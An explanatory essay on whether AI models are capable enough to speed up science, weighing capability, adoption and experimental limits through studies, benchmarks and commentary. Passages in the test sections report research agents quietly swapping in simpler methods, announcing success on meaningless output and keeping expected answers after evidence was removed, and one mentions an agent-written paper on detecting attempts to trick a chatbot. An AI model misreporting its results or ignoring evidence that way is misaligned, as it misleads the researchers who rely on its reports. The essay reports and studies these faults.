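# Are AI models capable enough to speed up science? The evidence for and against a capability limit

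## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can write, answer questions and produce computer code. Scientists quickly adopted them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many now use them to search the literature, debug code, plan experiments and draft papers. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and carry out multi-step tasks on its own. The heads of the leading AI companies expect these systems to speed up science enormously. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. *AI in Science*, by the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), compares that forecast with far more modest ones.

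Counts of papers and results so far show nothing close to Amodei's figure across science as a whole, although a few fields have sped up. Some people attribute the gap to the models, which they think are not yet capable enough to make discoveries. Others think the models are capable enough but scientists use them too little, or badly. A third group attributes the gap to parts of science that software hardly affects, such as experiments, grant decisions and approvals.

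### The weak form and the strong form

The weak form of the capability claim is that current models speed up some research tasks but not discovery. A commentator made nearly this claim in RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025). The commentator wrote that language models had proved useful for literature reviews, code and cleaning up drafts by people writing in a second language, but knew of no case in which one had produced a new conceptual discovery. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel had made a similar complaint two months earlier. The weak form does not explain why discovery hasn't sped up, so someone who blames slow adoption can accept all of it.

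The strong form adds the cause. It holds that better tools around the models, or better training for scientists, would not bring more discovery until the models themselves improve. Iyer and a co-author come near it in *Does AI speed up research?* After going through five stages of empirical research, they conclude that AI contributes least, "for now", to research judgement, often called research taste, which is the ability to choose questions worth asking and to see which results matter. They also say that AI helps a good deal with experiments. The strong form is much harder to establish than the weak one, because it is true only if a model that finds nothing new when a busy scientist types in one line would still fail with the right data, tools and instructions.

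Both forms also depend on what counts as a discovery. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, counts any advance in public knowledge, including a new invention or a more efficient version of an algorithm. The RAND commentator counts only ideas that people can grasp once somebody explains them in words, and can then build on, as they did with Darwin's natural selection. Reports of newly found security flaws in software rose sharply in 2026, partly thanks to AI. Under METR's definition these flaws are discoveries, so the weak form is already false for software security. The commentator's definition excludes them, so the reports have no bearing on the weak form.

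### Three meanings of "accelerate science"

The claim that AI speeds up science can mean that a task takes less time, that a researcher produces more, or that a field makes more discoveries per year. A gain of one kind can lead to a smaller gain of the next kind, or to none.

A May note on measuring productivity from METR (2026) gives an example in which a large speed-up on one task produces a smaller overall gain. A software engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. If the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, the result is four documents and eight pull requests. Speed-up is usually measured as the time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. The original day's work takes 8 hours without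 AI and 6 with it, a speed-up of 1.33. The new day's work takes 12 hours without AI and 8 with it, a speed-up of 1.5. If the engineer divides the time sensibly, the gain in value to the engineer lies between these two figures, so doubling the speed of half the job yields a gain of a third to a half.

The range widens as AI makes one kind of work much faster. In a second METR example, a pull request takes one hour instead of five, and the speed-up is 1.67 times on the old mix of work and 3 times on the new one. People do more of the work that AI has sped up, including tasks they wouldn't have bothered with before, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". A scientist who asks an agent for ten extra charts may truthfully report saving days on charts even though the research has hardly advanced.

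In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job. Using economic models, Kwa estimates that a researcher's total output more than doubled, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling.

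AI can make individual researchers more productive without speeding up their field. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41.3 million natural-science papers. The analysis found that researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but that AI adoption narrowed the range of topics studied by 4.63%. Castellacci and colleagues judge that there is good evidence for individual gains but not for an acceleration of the whole research system.

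A task can get faster without the field producing findings any faster. In an invented example, a biologist who studies ageing in mice needs four weeks to review the literature for a grant proposal, and a language model cuts that to two days. The biologist uses the spare weeks to write a second proposal, and so does everybody else in the field. The funder has money for the same number of projects as before. It still takes 12 to 18 months to get from submission to award, the usual range according to Blekhman in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, and each funded laboratory still has to breed its mice and wait for them to grow old. The field therefore reports as many findings per year as it did before.

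### The stages of a research project

The mouse example depends on a literature review being only one stage of a project. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the other stages with a team that wants a small molecule to bind to a malfunctioning protein. The team begins by reading what others have published about the protein. It chooses a question, perhaps because nobody knows of a molecule that binds to the protein. It designs the study by deciding what family of molecules to search, what would count as success and which candidates to try. It collects data by making the candidates and testing them in the laboratory. It then analyses the results, writes a paper and sends it to a journal, where other scientists review it. In practice, teams go back and forth between stages, and a difficulty in the design often sends them back to the question.

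Other writers divide research into different stages. Castellacci and colleagues start with funding and end with the use of results by others, while *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) has eight stages in four phases. The differences matter little as long as the list includes funding and review, which each take months and are easy to forget when one thinks of research as desk work.

Language models can help with every stage of research, but to very different degrees. Reading, analysis and writing mostly involve text and code, which the models can handle. Collecting data often means waiting for cells to grow or for people to sign up for a trial. Choosing the question takes research judgement, and whether models have enough of it is one of the main points in dispute.

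### Binding constraints and the three limits

A project with seven stages can be slow for many reasons at once. The binding constraint is the factor whose improvement would raise the rate of discovery most at a given time. *How AI could slow scientific progress* compares it to a toll booth that is causing delays on a highway. Suppose the road can carry 60 cars a minute and the booth lets through 20. Extra lanes do nothing. A second booth doubles the traffic to 40, and a third brings it to 60. A fourth adds nothing, because the road is now the constraint. Easing one constraint can make another one binding, so the factor that limited discovery most last year may not be the one that does this year.

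The idea comes from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) asked which reforms a poor country should try first when it cannot try them all. They assign each distortion *j* a number, λ<sub>j</sub>, which is the direct gain in welfare from reducing that distortion slightly, ignoring side effects on other distorted markets. They advise starting with the distortion that has the largest λ, and warn that it may not be the largest distortion. For example, a very high tax on foreign borrowing may hardly matter in a country with plenty of savings and nothing worth investing in. Similarly, an AI model's greatest weakness may have little to do with what is slowing a laboratory down.

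Whether research behaves like the road and the booth is itself open to argument. Agrawal and colleagues write scientific productivity as a product of four terms,

ω = α · β · γ · δ,

for productivity in generating questions, ideas, designs and tests. In a product, doubling any one term doubles the whole, however poor the others are. No stage is a toll booth in the strict sense, and the best stage to work on is the one with the most room to improve. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research tasks as complements, with a parameter for how strongly the slow ones hold back the rest. At the extreme, the slowest task alone sets the pace, and improvements anywhere else are worth nothing. Much of the disagreement about AI and science comes down to which of these two pictures is nearer the truth in a given field.

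Capability means what a model can do when it has the right information, tools and instructions. Adoption means how many scientists use a model, for which tasks, and how well they have fitted their work around it. Each of the three explanations for the missing acceleration then corresponds to a limit:

- A capability limit holds when better models would speed up research more than better use of the existing ones.
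- An adoption limit holds when better use of the existing models would speed up research more than better models.
- An experimental limit holds when experiments, funding, approvals or review set the pace, whatever the model or its use.

These are comparisons at the margin, for one field at one time. A field can be limited by capability even if today's models are useful there, and limited by adoption even if better models would also help.

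Some cases are hard to classify. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* lists three reasons why agents have become useful to scientists: stronger models, better "scaffolding" (the software around a model that helps it do more) and customisation to a scientist's needs. Only stronger models count as capability under the definitions above, so a laboratory that gets a discovery out of an old model by building better scaffolding has eased an adoption limit. Price is also an adoption limit, because a model that could make a discovery is still capable even if it costs too much for most people to run. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, put the value of one person's use of a coding agent at over $1,000 a month at list prices, and guessed that an attempt at new science would take at least ten times as much.

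The limits also interact. In the model that Agrawal and colleagues describe, better AI brings a larger gain when more scientists are expert in using it, and training scientists to use it brings a larger gain as AI improves.

### Which models, and when

The phrase "current models" refers to different models every few months. The RAND commentary of June 2025 discusses OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which were released that April. Patel's complaint also dates from April 2025. In August 2026, METR wrote that the lack of discoveries had been notable "just last year" and listed three problems from well-known lists in mathematics that people had solved with AI since January. One was the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question in algebra, for which Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample in three or more dimensions. Patel may well have been right in April 2025, but anyone who repeats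 the remark today is talking about different models.

Studies of programmers have gone out of date in the same way. In a 2025 study by METR, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. In a follow-up with newer models, more developers dropped out, largely because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) attributed this mainly to the developers' higher expectations of the tools, though it had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The developers most convinced that AI helps them were therefore the most likely to be missing from the data, so the follow-up could not simply replace the old figure with a new one.

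METR also estimates the length of the tasks a model can finish, measured in human working time. It earlier estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the revised figures, puts the recent pace at tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow. Between the RAND commentary and December 2026, the length would have grown about sixfold at the slower pace and about thirtyfold at the faster one. A verdict on models from before such growth needs rechecking, though finishing longer tasks is not the same as making discoveries.

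### Why forecasts depend on the answer

If capability is the binding constraint, science should speed up as models improve, though not necessarily in the same proportion. Models are improving quickly, and their progress is fairly easy to track. In Jones's model, a 1% rise in the productivity of research machines, such as AI and laboratory instruments, speeds up progress by 1% times the machines' share of the research budget, or 0.2% if that share is 20%. The effect weakens as machines get better at the same tasks and strengthens as they take on more tasks.

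If adoption is the limit, a better guide to how much AI will speed up science is how fast scientists and their institutions change the way they work. Computers are a discouraging precedent. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Blekhman recounts that the gains arrived in the late 1990s, after firms had spent more than a decade reorganising their work around computers. If experiments are the limit, such history helps little, and a forecaster would do better to look at how quickly laboratories, funders and regulators can move.

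The forecasts that are furthest apart differ on this point. Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years depends on very capable models achieving most of that progress despite delays in laboratories and clinics. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add at most 0.90% to GDP over ten years. His estimate leaves out any change in the process of science because he considers large advances of that kind unlikely within the decade.

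## The case that the models are not capable enough

In two essays of June and December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI models have not transformed skilled work because they can't yet do it. The essays are about office work in general, and science appears mainly in examples. The argument also applies to research, because laboratories depend on staff who learn on the job. Other writers make claims specific to science, about research judgement and the new theories that open up a field. Several groups have also tested models directly on research tasks, which removes the influence of scientists' working habits.

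### Slow uptake as evidence of missing ability

Programmers took up language models quickly, but Patel (2025) saw little value from them elsewhere in the economy by late 2025. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* attributes this to the models' limited ability and dismisses as "cope" the common explanation that any new technology needs time to spread. Patel argues that a model that could do whatever a skilled employee does at a computer would be easier for a firm to take on than a person. It could read all the firm's messages and documents in minutes and pick up the skills of the firm's other AI workers. Hiring a person is also risky because an employer can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones, whereas a firm that has vetted one copy of a model knows what the next copy will be like. Firms hire people all the time despite this risk, so they would take on equally able models even faster.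 Because they haven't, Patel concludes that the models must be less able than people.

Patel supports this with revenue figures. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would spend trillions on models that could replace them. He estimates that the AI companies' revenue fell short by a factor of ten thousand. But revenue is a poor measure of ability, because companies with similar models bid each other's prices down. A model could do a lot of valuable work and still earn its maker little. Patel himself expects competition to stay fierce and says that the three leading companies swap places every month or so. This objection doesn't affect the point about hiring, which doesn't depend on revenue.

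If the argument is sound, it shows that the models of 2025 could not do all of a skilled job. It does not establish a capability limit, because better use of those models might still have helped more than better models. Similarly, a spreadsheet can't do all of an accountant's job, but a firm whose accountants barely use spreadsheets may gain more from a training course than from the next version of the software.

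Patel (2025) had addressed this objection six months earlier in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which Patel takes to mean AI that could, say, completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.) He disagrees with people who think today's models would change the economy more than the internet did even if AI progress stopped. He guesses that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. His case for a capability limit depends on one ability that he thinks the models lack and that no amount of clever use can replace.

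### Learning on the job

The missing ability is learning from practice. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy up his podcast's transcripts, choose clips and help draft essays. He rated the results five out of ten. A human editor who started at that level would notice mistakes, learn the host's taste and get better. A model begins each session with the same abilities, and the user can only rewrite the instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next, who must play from the notes alone.

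He grants that models learn within a session. After he rewrote a few paragraphs of a draft himself, the model made good suggestions for the next one, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Some tools save a summary of a long session, but the summary can leave out important details. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo a hard-won improvement to a program because the summary didn't record the reason for it.

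In the December essay, Patel recounts a dinner at which a biologist said her recent work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this reply misses the point, because every laboratory prepares its slides differently and a working day contains a hundred small tasks that require this kind of local knowledge. Patel argues that training a separate model for each task would not be worthwhile, and that human workers are valuable because they don't need a training programme for each one.

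Patel also points out that AI companies pay for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job. He accepts that it is cheaper to teach a common skill like using a browser once than to have each user's copy of a model learn it again, but says that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company.

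Several critics thought that Patel was partly describing poor use of the models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, points out that if four paragraphs of Patel's own prose put a model on the right track, Patel could supply a set of such examples at the start of every session. In a reply included in the same post, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, guessed that simple extra training on examples would fix the podcast problems, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy feature. He also doubted that learning on the job is what limits models at most useful tasks. In mid-2025 they could not match a programmer who had three hours, and he thought this was typically because they were bad agents or got confused. Those weaknesses are also capability limits, but they differ from the one Patel describes, and ordinary progress in models might remove them.

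A laboratory could test the biologist's case in an afternoon by giving a model twenty labelled slides in its instructions and asking it to classify new ones. If the model does so reliably, the laboratory's problem is adoption. If it fails, and only a costly round of training helps, Patel is right about this task.

Models have since become better at learning within a task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra wrote the game mechanics down as logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of them. It learned from experience over the length of a game, whereas Patel was asking for what a video editor picks up in six months. Patel gave even odds that AI would manage that for any white-collar job by 2032, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo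 gave even odds that it would by the end of 2028.

### Skilled immigrants and unwritten knowledge

Patel supports the argument about hiring with a comparison from Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about AGI. Byrnes asks those who expect AI to spread slowly how highly skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants join the economy immediately. He says AGI will be able to join in the same way. An engineer who arrives from abroad doesn't know the firm or its customers, but the firm doesn't reorganize itself around the engineer. The engineer learns by asking questions, reading, watching and correcting mistakes.

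In the discussion under his post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes treats future AIs that match people across the board as extra people. He invites an objector to explain how an economy copes with a growing population, and says that his own answer is the same explanation with "humans" changed to "AGIs". This is not evidence about the models of 2025. Patel applies the comparison to existing models, and argues that because they don't fit into firms as immigrants do, they lack something that immigrants have.

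The word "immediately" overstates how well the immigrants do. Mowshowitz notes that in many jobs, new employees cost more than they bring in for years. American doctors spend four years in medical school and then about four more in hospital training that needs a subsidy. Employers also have established ways of hiring people, such as references, contracts and somebody to hold responsible for mistakes, but few equivalents for AI. Even a capable model would therefore face some delay. These delays seem unlikely to explain everything, since immigrants face many of them too, as well as visa rules, and firms still hire them in large numbers.

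Ethan Mollick, who studies management at the Wharton School, argues instead that organisations run on unwritten knowledge. A model that reads every document in a firm learns how the firm is supposed to work, but not that everybody ignores the official form or whom to ask when an order goes missing. Science has plenty of such knowledge. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, mention failed experiments, rejected grants, abandoned notebooks and the lists of dead ends that circulate inside laboratories, none of which reaches the models in training. On Mollick's view, even a very capable model would be slow to become useful in such a place, so slow uptake would be evidence about the workplace rather than the model's capability.

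Patel could reply that new employees don't get the unwritten knowledge in writing either. They pick it up by being there, and a model that can't do so lacks an ability that the employees have. The two sides agree on these facts but disagree about the remedy. If a laboratory could write down most of what its members know with reasonable effort, and a model then did the work well, better use of existing models would be enough. If much of the knowledge is hard to write down, like how to play the saxophone, only a model that learns by doing will help. The answer probably varies between laboratories. Models need the least help with programming, where the code and the record of changes to it are already text, and that is also where firms have adopted them fastest.

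### Research judgement

A model that knew a laboratory's habits would still need to know what is worth studying. In April 2025 Patel asked why models that had memorised so much of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery, when a moderately intelligent person with the same knowledge surely would have. Patel's remark is out of date since the discoveries of 2026, but many of them answered questions that mathematicians had posed long before, so they are weaker evidence about whether models can choose questions.

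Models may lack research judgement, and a bad choice of question wastes all the work that follows it. A model that speeds up reading, coding and writing but can't tell an important problem from a trivial one will lead to more papers but few discoveries. Patel argues that in knowledge work, a small share of people create a large share of the value, so comparing a model with the median worker overestimates what it can contribute. Even a model that matches people on average may therefore make few discoveries.

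Poor judgement in models need not hold research back as long as scientists can choose the questions themselves. It becomes the limiting factor only when agents can carry out projects faster than people can think of good ones, and few fields outside mathematics and software are near that point. However, projects also require judgement repeatedly after the question is chosen, for example when someone must decide whether to pursue an odd result.

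The largest test of models' scientific ideas is the survey by Bao and colleagues. The team collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, the background and the authors' own hypotheses. Another 26 models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Nineteen were chat models, five were reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), and two were "deep research" systems that search the web. The team asked each author to rate five of the proposals for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and to say how willing they would be to adopt them. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

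The ratings clustered around the middle of the scale in every field and were lowest in social science. The chat models' ideas for a given paper were similar, while the reasoning models' ideas varied more. Every model was less likely than the scientists to propose a null hypothesis, which claims that something has no effect. This gap matters because much of science consists of ruling things out. The team attributes the gap to the literature that models learn from, since journals rarely publish null results.

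These results are weaker evidence of poor judgement than they may seem. The scientists didn't rate any ideas from human colleagues, so a middling score doesn't show that the models are worse than people. The scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. Each model received the puzzle ready-made, so the survey measured how well it answered a question, not how well it could choose one. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), an earlier study with more than 100 researchers in language technology, did compare AI ideas with human ones. Raters gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. The two did not differ significantly in feasibility or overall quality.

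*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared ideas from newer research agents with papers that scientists wrote as follow-ups to the same starting papers. It estimated the potential impact of each from the citations of the most similar existing papers. The agents' ideas scored 0.387 on average, 21.3% lower than the human papers' 0.492. They scored lower in 11 of 12 fields, and the difference in mathematics was not significant. But the measure is rough, since its scores for human papers had a correlation of only 0.155 with the citations those papers received. The comparison also favours the humans, because a finished paper comes from an idea that somebody already thought worth pursuing.

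There is some evidence that models can learn part of what scientists call taste from enough examples. Bao and colleagues found that existing models did little better than chance at picking which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. The team then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on the scientists' ratings. In biology, the trained model picked the more novel idea 69% of the time. For comparison, two reviewers of the same conference submissions agree about 61% of the time, although that is a different task. The team cautions that the model learned today's taste, whereas a field's standards change as it makes discoveries.

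In the newest models, judgement does not seem to improve automatically with problem-solving ability. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, backed by mostly negative reactions from other users, not a measurement. It is still relevant to science, because understanding the purpose of a request is similar to understanding the purpose of a result.

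### Prediction and new frameworks

*Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, a 2026 Asimov Press essay, argues that current AI is very good at prediction within an existing framework but is not set up to make the rare discoveries that replace the framework and change how a whole field thinks. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists had separate laws for different electrical and magnetic phenomena. James Clerk Maxwell replaced them with four equations, which implied that waves nobody had yet detected could travel through space. Those waves became the basis of radio. According to the essay, a system trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted those measurements perfectly but would never have found radio.

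The essay's best example is the physician William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in London and found more of them on low ground. He believed that foul air caused disease and collected at the bottom of hills. In fact, low districts had more deaths because they were closer to the contaminated Thames. A model trained on Farr's records could have found finer patterns and predicted which neighbourhoods would suffer next, but it could not have identified water as the cause, because the records were about air. The essay warns of "hypernormal science", in which fields keep getting better at answering the questions they already ask.

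The example reflects the limits of the data as much as those of the model. John Snow, a doctor of the same period, made the case for water by finding out where households got theirs. A model that could only fit Farr's tables would be stuck, but an agent that could ask for other data would not be, at least in principle. The argument therefore applies best to specialised predictors such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Language models are trained on text about many frameworks and can write down rival explanations in words or equations. Tests are needed to find out whether they do this well when no textbook contains the answer, because it can't be inferred from how they were trained. Astra's private shorthand for the ARC games is a very small example of inventing a vocabulary, and the games were designed to have rules that could be found.

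Another difficulty is that a framework an AI proposed in 2025 might not be recognisable as one yet. The essay itself recounts that Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's rival theory at first explained the known data about equally well, and that Einstein's won out because it proved more fruitful over the years. The argument also explains little about the present pace of science, since most of the progress in any year takes place within existing frameworks. If models were excellent at that kind of work, most fields would have sped up already, even without a new framework.

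### Tests on research tasks

Tests of ordinary research work are more relevant to that question. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics to name recurring tasks from their own projects, which led to 43 tasks and 1,125 questions. The best models scored 0.71 in biology (Claude Opus 4.1), 0.60 in chemistry (Claude Sonnet 4.5), 0.75 in materials and 0.60 in physics (both GPT-5). GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA-Diamond, a standard set of difficult science questions.

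The averages hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on 48 questions about planning how to synthesise a molecule, but 0.23 on 31 questions about working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum, a readout of how its atoms respond to radio waves in a magnetic field. A chemist who needs both skills will be held up by the weaker one. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer hardly helped. Going from medium to high effort changed its biology score from 0.70 to 0.69 and its physics score from 0.58 to 0.60. Models from different companies also tended to fail on the same questions, so asking several of them and taking a vote would not help much.

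Song and colleagues also put models in charge of eight small research projects, in which a model proposes a candidate, a simulation evaluates it and the model tries again. The models' scores on questions did not reliably predict how well they did on the projects. No model was good at questions about transition metal complexes, which are metal atoms with other molecules attached. Yet GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the best of 1.37 million such complexes for a given property within 100 suggestions. In synthesis planning, models that answered the questions well often proposed invalid reactions when they had to plan a whole route, and the older GPT-4o did best. A model's score on one skill therefore doesn't prove whether it can do research that seems to need that skill.

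The published scores stop at models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 pro, so they are not direct evidence about the GPT-6 generation. The more expensive GPT-5 pro already answered nine questions that all the other models got wrong. *MolQuest* (2026) has since introduced a test of how well agents work out chemical structures, the skill on which GPT-5 did so badly.

#### Responding to evidence

Kevin Jablonka, N. M. Anoop Krishnan and their colleagues studied how AI agents reach their answers as well as whether the answers are right. The agents did laboratory reasoning, such as identifying the chemicals in an unknown solution, and could use tools that simulated an experiment or, in some cases, ran real equipment. The team tested three language models, each in one set-up that only provided the tools and another that also prompted the model to explain its approach before and after using them.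 The researchers then annotated each step of 619 tasks. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that the agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and made unsupported claims in 53%. They changed their output in response to contradictory evidence only 26% of the time.

The team's paper, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), adds that the agents got nearly perfect scores when assembling a known workflow but had trouble forming and revising a hypothesis. It is easy to ignore evidence "at least once" in a long task, and people do it too. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) concedes that people don't spontaneously ask what the evidence would look like if they were wrong. It says that scientists learn to do this through years of training, and that current reasoning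 models with tools still don't do it reliably.

Science News noted that agents built on reasoning models had not yet taken Jablonka and Krishnan's test. A different test from October 2026 suggests a similar limit in newer agents. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes giving agents, including ones built on Anthropic's Claude, altered versions of biological data sets. When the researchers only shuffled the data and renamed things, the agents' answers stayed the same 98% of the time, as often as when the researchers simply reran the agents. When the researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer, the benchmark still gave the Claude agents 77% of its credit. The agents noticed that the evidence was gone but often gave the expected answer anyway. They also often kept their answer when the researchers reversed the evidence.

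An agent that does this may be relying on what it already knows about the biology, and its answer may well be true. But the habit is a serious fault in an agent looking for something new, because the data will then be its only guide. The test covered only 18 tasks from one benchmark and 4 from another, each run three times.

#### Carrying a project through

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to have AI agents produce entire machine-learning papers with as little human help as possible. Six agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the stages from idea to outline, and Claude Code did the programming and writing. Three of the four projects failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth became a paper that passed human and AI review at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems to be first authors.

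The team's forum post, also titled *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, explains why that paper was accepted. The three failed projects involved training complicated models or coordinating several agents, while the successful one needed only data analysis, so mistakes were easy to recover from. It tested whether attempts to trick a chatbot can be detected by checking if its answers to the same prompt vary. The method failed because well-trained chatbots refuse in nearly the same words each time, and the agents made that failure the paper's finding. The conference accepted 48 of 254 submissions, and this one was a borderline case. People still chose the ideas, stepped in during the work and toned down the claims.

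The other projects went wrong in ways that a supervisor would recognise. When a program ran too slowly, the agents replaced the planned method with a simpler one. They announced success when the output was meaningless. In one case they tested a hypothesis even though their baseline, the standard method they meant to improve on, was performing 95% below its published level, so the comparison was uninformative. Four projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the team says it observed these patterns but did not measure them.

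Later agents had more time and money but ran into some of the same trouble. R&D World reported, in an article about GPT-6 Astra, that agents working on their own for six days with budgets of $3,000 competently reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they also kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments, and their papers were scored "reject" and "strong reject".

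#### Reliability

A model that can do a task may not do it every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* by giving 18 models 544 easy questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The lenient score counts a family if the model gets the questions right at least once in four tries. The strict score counts it only if the model gets every variant right on every try. The five best models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right and had a perfect lenient score, but averaged 85.8% on the strict one. Across all 18 models, the gap between lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

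A strict pass takes 16 correct answers in a row. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would pass 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or about 61%, of families. The best models pass far more than that, so their mistakes must cluster in certain questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text. Clustered errors are easier to guard against than scattered ones, because a biologist who knows where they occur can check a model's answers about images more carefully than its answers about tables.

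The questions are not scientific, and the team kept only those that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the scores are a poor measure of everyday error rates. But the test is recent. The team used models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to choose the questions in May and June 2026, and Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that leading models made significant progress on them over the six months to November.

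### Poor prompting, missing tools and faulty tests

The standard objection to all such results is that a low score may reflect the instructions or tools the testers gave the model. A score from any one set-up is therefore a lower bound on the model's capability, and the gap can be large. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same games with two harnesses, which are programs that pass information between a model and its task. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. The second run also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

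The objection is a fair criticism of several of the tests above. Song and colleagues list their use of a single search strategy and prompting protocol as a limitation. They also say that many of the hardest tasks need simulators and other specialised software, and that some are close to impossible for human experts without tools. The agents that wrote the machine-learning papers were deliberately given little supporting software, and the team had to add session logs to stop them from forgetting earlier decisions. Kelly and colleagues left out tools on purpose so that the scores would reflect the model alone.

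Jablonka and Krishnan's study holds up better. They report that the bad reasoning habits persisted in every set-up the team tried, including some extreme interventions. If the agents lacked only better instructions, at least one set-up should have helped a good deal. But the result covers three models and doesn't rule out a set-up that would work but that nobody has thought of.

The test itself can also be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used set of very hard questions from many subjects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 of its physics questions, which found that the official answers to 16 were incorrect or made no physical sense. A model that reasoned perfectly could have lost marks on all 16. Faulty scoring can also overstate a model's ability, as it did when the Claude agents earned most of the credit for conclusions that their data no longer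 supported.

Patel's own experience is open to the same doubt. Mowshowitz thinks a hundred hours of tinkering is very little compared with the work a firm could put into a tool it really needed, or the years that go into training a person. Patel could answer that a new editor needs no team of engineers to become useful. On that view, the work a laboratory must do before a model becomes useful is a measure of what the model lacks, and it should decrease as models improve.

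## The case that models are capable enough and poorly used

Patel expects that fitting a model into a laboratory will take less work as models improve. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect most of that work to remain, because they think it lies outside the model. If they are right, today's models could do a good deal for science that people are not yet using them for.

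### Why general technologies pay off late

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people benefit from a technology when they use it, not when a company develops it, and that this takes four stages. A company trains a more capable model, somebody builds a product around it, users learn to work with the product, and organisations change their structure and rules. In the last stage, governments may also have to change the law. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model mainly speeds up the first. In a genetics laboratory, for example, the stages might be a model that can analyse DNA data, a program that gives it access to the laboratory's files, a student who learns which results to check, and a hospital committee that agrees to share patients' data.

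Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who switched to electric power around 1900 often put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. Some institutions take even longer to change. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious.

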